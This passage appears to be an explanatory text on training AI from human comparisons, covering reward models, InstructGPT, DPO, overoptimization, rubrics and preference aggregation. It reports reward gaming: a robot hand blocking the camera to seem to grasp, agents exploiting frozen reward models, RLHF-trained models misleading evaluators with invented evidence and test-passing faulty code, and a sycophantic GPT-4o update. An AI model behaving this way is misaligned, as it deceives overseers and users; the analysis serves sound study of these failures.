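The backflip was meant to test learning when the target cannot be written as a program. Hopper's standard task rewards moving forward, not flipping. One of the researchers compared about 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, while the agent accumulated some 70 hours of simulated experience. The agent learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the flip. With 800 comparisons, the same method taught a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, it taught an agent playing the driving game Enduro to stay level with other cars, though changes in the background confused the agent.

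The paper says it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for these behaviours. However, a footnote to OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) says the team wrote one for the backflip in two hours. It is essentially one line of code that multiplies a measure of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height and effort. The robot trained on it did flip, but the post calls its backflip "a lot less elegant" than that of the robot trained on comparisons.

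So a backflip can be written as a program, but the team hadn't managed to write one for elegance. That makes the backflip closer to the comfortable couch than any of the Atari scores. But the evidence for it is much thinner, because the people who trained the robot also chose and judged the videos. It would have been fairer to show both flips to strangers without telling them which was which.

### What each part contributed

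Christiano and colleagues removed one component of their method at a time, using simulated answers. In one version, the judge gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparing two clips. On the robot tasks, the model learned much better from comparisons, probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made the totals hard to predict. Comparisons can therefore be easier for the machine to learn from, as well as being easier for people to give. On Atari, where the researchers had cut all rewards down to a similar size, neither kind of answer was consistently better.

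Single frames worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per second of video. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time increased linearly with clip length.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training was the most revealing change. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so it kept the ball in play indefinitely. A beginner loses far more points than it wins, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few scored ones. The policy was then optimised against a reward model that had learned to penalise losing points but not to reward scoring them.

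This can happen with any fixed reward model, because the comparisons cover only behaviour that the agent has already shown. Some predictions about other behaviour will be too high, and training a policy to maximise predicted reward will tend to produce behaviour whose reward is overestimated. If people are still comparing clips, they can see the new behaviour and mark it down. Christiano and colleagues conclude that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

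### The hand that seemed to grasp

Continued feedback helps only if people can see what is wrong. In OpenAI's account, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators preferred these clips, and each new answer strengthened the mistake. The reward model had correctly learned what people would choose, but the camera view misled them.

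The team fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge, which they could do because somebody had noticed that the hand only appeared to be holding the object. The target was for the hand to hold the object, but people could only judge whether it seemed to from the angle they were shown. If both earn the same reward, training does not favor actually holding the object over appearing to. This difference matters whenever the picture is only evidence about something else. It may not matter for a graceful movement, because a movement that looks graceful to everyone arguably is graceful.

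### Demonstrations and frozen reward models

A person can't reward behaviour that never appears. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can wander for a very long time without achieving anything, so nearly every comparison is between two clips in which nothing happens. Ibarz and colleagues therefore gave the agent recordings of an expert player, which it first learned to imitate. It then improved using a reward model and up to 6,800 comparisons. In some runs, more comparisons were generated automatically by labelling any clip of the expert as better than a clip of the agent's early play.

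The agent made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye without demonstrations. Demonstrations typically cut the human time needed to reach a given score by about half. The table shows average scores for agents that had the demonstrations and the extra comparisons from a simulated judge. The last column shows average scores for agents that had the demonstrations and the real game score.

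| Game | Expert | Agent, learned reward | Agent, real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

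Although the learned reward was based on less than 1% of the agent's experience, it outperformed the real score in two games. It did worse in seven, and one reason, seen in Seaquest, is that comparisons don't convey how much better one outcome is than another. The player has to bring divers to the surface, which is worth far more than shooting another fish, but the agent stayed underwater and kept shooting.

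Ibarz and colleagues then measured exploitation directly. They froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept climbing while the true score collapsed. A reward model that worked for one agent can therefore fail for the next, which may reach situations that the first never did. Language models trained against a fixed reward model have a similar problem.

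When the comparisons continued throughout training, the researchers saw temporary drops of this kind but no lasting ones. They take this as a sign that continued feedback prevents exploitation in Atari games. This is good evidence for games in which a clip shows everything relevant, but in some tasks, such as the robot hand, it doesn't.

In runs with human judges, people put more weight on hitting the ball than on scoring in Pong and Breakout. The agent could then sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down deaths, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. The judges were trying to help by rewarding steps in the right direction, which had worked in Enduro. Rewarding such steps can speed up learning, but it can ruin learning if the agent can collect the reward for a step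 without going any further.

### Simulated teachers with human failings

Between 5% and 10% of the human answers in the Atari experiments were mistakes. Most simulated judges never make mistakes, so Lee and colleagues built five that each have one flaw. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it is unreliable on close pairs. A third is short-sighted and multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each step back from the end of the clip, so an event 20 steps before the end counts for 12% of its value. The fourth skips pairs in which neither clip is any good, and the fifth calls similar clips a tie.

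The researchers tested two learning methods, an updated version of the 2017 method and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE first has the agent practise reaching as many different situations as possible, so that people have varied clips to compare even without an expert's demonstrations. It did better in most of the tests. Both methods coped well with judges who declined to choose, and on the four-legged robot they did better with these judges than with one who always picked a winner. But both often did badly when some answers were wrong, and label smoothing, a standard remedy that treats every answer as slightly uncertain, did not help.

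These flaws are still fairly mild, because every simulated judge starts from the hidden reward and then distorts it. None is based on a slightly different goal, like that of the people who rewarded hitting the ball.

### Asking people about more than one thing

Recent work with real robots has revisited which question to ask people. Suppose one clip shows a robot moving toast to a plate with its fingers instead of the spatula, and another shows it using the spatula but dropping the toast. People may reasonably disagree, or change their minds, about which is better overall. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name their own criteria, such as "speed" or "hygiene", and compare the two attempts on each. The reward model takes the name of the criterion as an input, so it can apply what it learns about one criterion, such as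 "fast", to a similar one, such as "efficient".

For the toast task, 295 pairs of attempts produced 1,477 comparisons under 41 different names. Each comparison took roughly half as long as an overall judgement, because people watched the videos once and answered about five questions. People evidently don't have a complete list of what they want before they see the attempts, because their criteria changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first asked whether it made each fold at all, and later whether it left wrinkles.

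On four real tasks, with 20 trials per method on each, the new method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points. Its advantage in simulation was less consistent. At rearranging objects, it succeeded 84% of the time, against 79% for the single-question method given as many comparisons, a difference within the margin of error. It was clearly better on a task that combined a goal with a demand for speed. Someone must still decide how much of each quality to ask for when the robot is deployed, so the method postpones the trade-off between those qualities without removing it.

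### Comparisons that nobody made

Other researchers have tried to avoid collecting new human answers. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million recordings of robots and people carrying out tasks. They started from a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, and generated the comparisons by rule. They ranked a successful attempt above a failed one, an attempt at the requested task above an attempt at another task, and a video played forwards above the same video with part of it reversed, since the reversed part shows the work being undone.

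Training on comparisons made the model better at ranking attempts in new scenes. The researchers measured how well its scores ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts, using a version of Kendall's rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation. A model trained only to estimate progress in successful recordings had a correlation of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64.

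Liang and colleagues then used Robometer as the reward for a real robot arm. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of training, but reached only 55% with another reward model, RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the arm picked up the wrong object, and training then reinforced the error. The arm was again exploiting a fixed reward model, this time outside a simulator. Robometer was also fixed but did not fail in this way, so a broad enough set of comparisons may leave fewer errors to exploit. However, each success rate comes from only 20 trials (17 successes with Robometer and 11 with RoboReward), and longer training might have found errors to exploit in Robometer as well.

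The rules also limit what such a model can learn, because they check only the fact of whether the arm moved the right object. They don't measure how gracefully it moved, except where grace correlates with success.

A vision-language model can also replace the person and compare clips one pair at a time. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), the model receives the first, middle and last frame of each clip and a description of the task. It first describes and compares the two clips, and a second request turns that text into a preference. *PRIMT* (2025) checked such answers against those of human experts and found that the model's answers were generally more accurate for pairs that looked clearly different than for pairs that looked similar. This is a drawback late in training, when most attempts are decent and differ only slightly.

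Three still frames from one camera also give a judge even less information than the evaluators had with the robot hand. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) deals with part of this problem by making the robot transparent during training, so the arm can't block the judge's view of the drawer or button it is supposed to move. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real arm someone would have to add cameras or edit the arm out of the picture.

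## Language models trained on human comparisons

A person judging a short text can read all of it, whereas a person judging a robot arm sees only what the camera shows. The reader can assess the text's length, tone and clarity directly, though some of its claims may be hard to check.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, each token is an action and the finished reply is the trajectory. The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues therefore applies to text almost unchanged, with people comparing replies instead of clips. The model receives the predicted reward only when the reply is complete.

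### Summaries of Reddit posts

People can recognise a good summary more easily than they can define one. The usual formula for scoring summaries, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that ROUGE agreed with people's choices between two summaries about 57% of the time when both came from models trained to imitate human summaries. When the summaries came from models that had already been improved using human comparisons, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

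"Learning to summarize from human feedback" published 64,832 comparisons in which paid labellers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers used these comparisons to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. People preferred its summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, was preferred to them 43% of the time.

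For models with 6.7 billion parameters, summary length explained about a third of the gap between the two ways of training. The reward model also scored longer summaries too highly. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by writing detailed instructions, answering questions in a chat room and tracking how often labellers agreed with them. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. The target was therefore the researchers' idea of a good summary, which the labellers applied many thousands of times.

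### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters and had learned to continue text from the internet, which made it an awkward assistant. When asked about the purpose of a list in some code, it produced four multiple-choice options, as if it were continuing an exam paper. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 models to do what users asked and named the results InstructGPT.

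| Stage | Prompts | What people did | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 13,000 | Wrote good replies | Trained GPT-3 to imitate them |
| Comparisons | 33,000 | Ranked 4 to 9 replies to each prompt | Fitted a reward model, with the same kind of loss as in 2017 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing | Trained the language model to raise the predicted reward |

Ranking four replies gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties. These contain less information than the same number of separate judgements, because the comparisons for each prompt reuse the same few replies. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They prevented this by processing all the comparisons for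 a prompt at once.

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, while classification and question answering, the tasks that are easiest to score automatically, made up about 18%.

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do the labelling, after testing how well candidates spotted harmful or sensitive text and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from Southeast Asia or the United States. To save money, the researchers usually had only one person judge each comparison, although labellers often disagreed.

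Labellers were told to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data. The researchers reversed this order for the final evaluation because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They had not addressed conflicts between these goals in training because teaching a model when to refuse raised design questions that they weren't ready to answer.

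Labellers preferred replies from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good replies. A separate group of labellers, who had not produced any training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. On tasks where a reply should use only the text supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's replies contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

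The small model was much better than GPT-3 at attempting the task, so its win doesn't mean that it had more knowledge. Part of that improvement came from the demonstrations. The prompts may also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers wrote many of them for its earlier versions, but the results were similar for prompts that people had sent to GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

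The labellers' instructions also had unintended effects on the model. InstructGPT, for example, answered that nobody could accurately predict what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this tendency to hedge arose because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

### What β does

Both projects trained the language model on the learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to a reply y, π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives to it, and r(y) for the learned reward. For one prompt, training tries to maximise

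average of r(y) − β·D, where D = average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

with both averages taken over replies that the trained model writes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from always writing the same sort of reply, and it keeps the replies similar to those on which the reward model learned.

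The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves β·ln Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

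Suppose a user asks how to keep a cat off a couch, and the starting model gives only two replies. It suggests putting a warm cushion elsewhere 20% of the time and using foil the other 80%. The reward model scores the cushion reply 0.2 higher. At the optimum, the odds of the cushion reply are exp(0.2/β) times their starting value.

| β | Odds of the cushion multiplied by | Share of replies that suggest the cushion |
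|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 99.98% |

Under the reward model's Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 means that about 55% of people would choose the cushion. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. At the optimum, a β that small can turn a slight preference among readers into a nearly fixed habit in the model, though a training run can stop well short of the optimum.

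### Training without a separate reward model

The rearranged formula also offers a shortcut. It gives the reward of any reply in terms of two probabilities, apart from the term β·ln Z, which is the same for every reply to a prompt. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on differences in reward, so that term cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train a language model on comparisons in one step. If people preferred reply w to reply l, the method, usually shortened to DPO, reduces

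loss = −ln σ( β·ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β·ln(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

where σ is the logistic function. This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the language model's own probabilities in place of the reward.

In the cat example at β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the cushion's probability from 20% to 65%, a factor of 3.24, and lowers the foil's from 80% to 35%, a factor of 0.44. Dividing the first factor by the second gives 7.4, whose natural logarithm is 2, and multiplying that by β gives the reward gap of 0.2. If 55 of 100 people prefer the cushion, DPO's average loss is lowest at this same policy. DPO therefore targets the same policy as fitting a reward model and then training against it.

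DPO needs only the stored comparisons, whereas developers previously had to train an additional network and keep generating new replies while the language model learned. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits DPO with making training simpler and more stable.

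The equivalence assumes many comparisons of every pair of replies. If only one person compared the two cat replies and chose the cushion, DPO's loss keeps falling as the probability of the foil reply approaches zero, whatever the value of β. Training also pushes a reward model to exaggerate the gap between the replies, but developers can check the reward model on new comparisons before they train anything against it. Basic DPO also collects no comparisons of the replies the model learns to write during training. The Pong agent trained only on early comparisons went wrong because it lacked the same kind of feedback.

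### When a higher score means a worse reply

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust their reward model. They trained several models against an early version of it, with penalties of different strengths, and had labellers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. With light training, people liked the summaries better. With more training, people liked them less while the predicted reward continued to rise, and eventually the reward model gave high scores to the summaries that people liked least.

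Measuring this precisely would take many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised replies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold reward.

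One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. This has a divergence of ln n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 replies. If d is the square root of the divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the replies are no better than those of the starting model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning also rises and falls, but at larger divergences.

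Larger reward models and more comparisons gave a higher gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The divergence penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Random error in the learned score can't explain the whole pattern. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A reply that scores 2 points above the mean then has an expected true quality only 1 point above the mean, so the score overstates how good it is. But a reply that scores 4 points above the mean is still better, on average, than one that scores 2, so true quality should not fall as the score rises. Since it did fall, the errors must have had some other structure.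 They may have been larger for replies unlike any in the training data, as seems to have happened with the frozen reward models in the Atari games.

DPO has the same weakness, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies and found that this rate followed the second of the two formulas. Correcting for length did not remove the problem.

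In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and chose the best of up to 8,192 replies. The gain grew roughly as the square root of either the divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so by this rule alone it would raise the gain by only about 40%.

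Their explanation assumes that the quality of each reply is an independent draw from a bell curve. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M replies, and the best of m such draws is only about √(2·ln m) standard deviations above average. This leaves out the main purpose of a reward model, which is to judge replies that nobody has compared. The formula still fits the data well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model (1 would be a perfect fit). However, the plain logarithm reached 0.990, so the square root is less certain than the very slow growth. The judge was again a network, and the experiment used no reinforcement learning.

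### Wrong answers that convince more people

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a better judge could have seen that the replies had got worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training also makes errors harder for people to catch. The tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could count the errors people missed.

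In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators experienced in reading and question answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. People earned more money for correct decisions, and nobody knew whether a reply came from the model before or after training. The table gives the change in how often people judged replies correct overall, and the share of wrong answers they accepted.

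| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of such arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, with two simple tests as the reward | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

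Training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks, but it led them to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that an evaluator had time to write. Training had rewarded outputs that looked right, just as it had rewarded the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

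The time limit made the reading task especially hard. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But one of the reward models was trained on answers from people who compare chatbot replies for free, and they may spend even less time. The language models had only 7 billion parameters, and the size of the effect may differ in newer systems.

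In the programming task, the researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the tests people wrote for themselves. When they rewarded full correctness, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining errors fooled people far less often. This suggests that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors misleading.

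### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A flattering reply can win a comparison without containing any factual error. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and released the update. Because it had changed several things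 at once, its account doesn't establish how much the button-based reward contributed.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found sycophancy across 11 models. The models' replies endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the model again.

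A reward model trained on those ratings would correctly predict people's choices by giving flattery a higher reward. If readers choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time, the reward gap is 0.2, as in the cat example, and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of flattery by 7.4. More comparisons of the same sort would only measure the preference more accurately. To get a different result, developers have to ask a different question, such as whether the advice still seems good a month later, or decide themselves to penalise flattery.

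### Rewards that a program can check

A program can check some replies without a human judge. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run code on a set of tests, or check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers and a required layout, with no human comparisons and no learned reward model. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because it expected the language model to exploit their errors during long training. It did use learned reward models to train the finished R1 on general requests,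 where it wanted the replies to be helpful and harmless.

Developers now commonly train on the check where one exists, and elsewhere they combine human comparisons with written criteria and evaluations by other models.

A check can also be too narrow. The two simple tests in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were exact and automatic, but the model learned to write faulty programs that passed people's tests. Checking a final number does not test the reasoning behind it, and a proof checker can confirm a valid proof of a statement that someone translated wrongly. Still, a developer who finds such a gap can usually add a test, which fixes the problem much more definitely than collecting more opinions.

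### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric divides the judgement of a reply into smaller questions. For the cat on the couch, it might give 3 points for a method that doesn't frighten the cat, 2 for suggesting somewhere else for the cat to sleep and 1 for staying under 100 words. A short reply that suggests only foil would earn 4 of the 6 points, or 0.67, if the judge decides that foil doesn't frighten the cat. A program can count the words, but a language model usually judges the rest, and the total becomes the reward.

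*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote a separate rubric for each question with the help of a reference answer, and another model applied it during training. On *HealthBench*, a set of health conversations, the best version scored up to 28% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's single overall score. But *HealthBench* also uses rubrics and a model as judge, so some of the gain may reflect skill at satisfying rubrics rather than better advice. Doctors could separate the two by comparing answers without knowing which model wrote them.

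*HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large attempt by OpenAI to write down expert judgement. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. GPT-4.1 judges whether replies meet the criteria. To check it, the researchers compared its decisions on some of these criteria with those of physicians. It scored 0.71 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. In five of seven subject areas, it matched the physicians' decisions better than the average physician did.

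Model judges agree less impressively with experts when asked simply which reply is better. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*, Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues (2025) found that model judges and specialists agreed 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, where guessing between two replies would give 50%. The measures differ too much for a direct comparison with the physicians' study, but a narrow question plausibly leaves less room for disagreement. Experts also disagree with one another, so no judge could match all of them 100% of the time.

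### Whether a rubric writes the target down

The word limit in the cat rubric can be written as a program, but "doesn't frighten the cat" still requires somebody to decide whether foil is frightening. Most rubrics for open-ended writing consist largely of phrases that require this kind of judgment. They specify which questions the judge must answer and how much each answer counts, but the judge still has to decide the answers.

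In 2022, OpenAI gave human labellers written instructions for evaluating InstructGPT's replies. The instructions defined helpful, truthful and harmless with examples, and generally ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Labellers could make an exception if one reply was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not one where mistakes could cause serious harm. The instructions did not need to define "much" or "slightly", because labellers could judge them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that by writing the instructions and answering labellers' questions, they trained the model on their own preferences as well as the labellers'. When a model applies the instructions instead, the writer still influences the result, but the model's tendencies in judging replies replace the labellers'.

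One advantage of writing the criteria down is that people can read a rubric, object to a line and change it, whereas a reward model's preferences are spread across billions of parameters. A rubric can also rule out habits that comparisons would reward. The report on *Kimi K2* (2025), a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a rubric that forbids opening a reply with praise for the user or the question, and forbids passages that explain why the reply is good. Someone had to notice or foresee each of these habits before the rubric could forbid it. The developers acknowledge that their rubrics may still favour replies that sound confident when the question is uncertain.

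Anything a rubric leaves out has no effect on the training score. A program trained on a couch rubric that lists only thick cushions and soft fabric could design an uncomfortable-looking couch. To check for this, someone would have to show people pairs of couches with different rubric scores and ask which looks more comfortable. If they often picked the lower-scoring couch, someone would have to work out what to add to the rubric.

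## What a single learned score does when people disagree

If some shoppers think couch A looks more comfortable than couch B and others disagree, a learned score still gives each couch one number. Disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people scored each of about 12,000 pairs of chatbot replies. In 24% of the pairs, people disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

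### Error and difference of taste

Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness or unclear instructions, and some from people wanting different things. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the first kind noise and the second kind signal, and argues that researchers should record and analyse the signal rather than try to remove it.

As with the crowd kernel, when many people each choose once between couches A and B, a 70/30 split can mean that everyone wavers, choosing A 70% of the time, or that people have firm but different tastes. Asking each person again helps distinguish these cases, because only 58% of the waverers would repeat their answer, while everyone with firm tastes would.

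Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that enough repeated answers from one person about the same pairs would reveal that person's utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant. With only one answer from each unidentified person, a program can't even sort people into groups.

The odd-one-out answers pointed to stable differences between people, but many people changed their choice between two chatbot replies after three days. Dropping a few bad annotators probably wouldn't fix this inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* measured how inconsistent each annotator was in the PluriHarms dataset and found a continuous range instead of a split between good and bad annotators. Most were still more consistent than if they had answered at random.

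When annotators can't be asked the same questions again, their reading behaviour may hint at whether they were undecided. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), people who went back and forth between two replies at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the researchers take as a sign of indecision.

### How the option most people prefer can lose

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes. Of the people comparing three couches, 55% rank them A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45. Voting theorists call A the Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each of the others.

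A program collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair and fits a Bradley–Terry model. The best-fitting utilities are 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C, so B ranks first.

| Pair | People who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three utilities can reproduce all the percentages in the middle column, but the fit reproduces each couch's total expected wins. A wins an average of 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 of its two comparisons, and the model predicts 0.37 + 0.73, which is also 1.10. B's total is 0.45 + 1 = 1.45, and C's is 0.45.

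This always happens if each option has its own adjustable utility. Write P(x,z) for the share of people who prefer x to z, r for the fitted utilities and σ for the logistic function. Changing r(x) slightly changes the average loss in proportion to

Σ [σ(r(x) − r(z)) − P(x,z)], summed over the options z

At the best fit this is zero, so predicted wins equal actual wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) complete the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If a comparison of x with itself counts as half a win, the predicted total for x is f(r(x)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)). The function f is the same for every option and increases with t, so the option with more wins must have the higher utility.

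Ranking options by their average share of wins is called the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted it for elections in the 18th century. Halpern and colleagues trace the result that predicted wins equal actual wins back to Zermelo's work on chess. A real reward model only approximates the Borda count, because it is trained on limited data and uses the same network to score every reply.

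Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the effect. If a starting model suggests A and B equally often and the penalty β is 0.1, the optimal policy suggests B about 200 times as often as A.

### The compromise and the options around it

Choosing B may be reasonable, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of people rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. The usual objection is that this rewards blandness, since a distinctive couch that half the shoppers love and half hate can lose to one that nobody minds.

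The influence of C is harder to defend. Everyone thinks C is worse than B, yet A would win if C were left out of the comparisons. If a program draws both options in each comparison at random, with A and B equally likely, A comes first when C makes up less than 10% of the draws, and B comes first when C makes up more. A language model might write the same poor answer in several wordings, each of which adds to C's share, so the ranking of A and B can change even though nobody's preferences have.

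Cleaning the data can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers treat the minority's answers on each pair as noise and keep only the majority's choice. Options are then ranked by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. A wins both of its contests and comes first.

### Strong preferences among a minority

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the Borda result applies to more than differences between people. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the model, such as who is answering, what instructions they have, or a lapse of attention.

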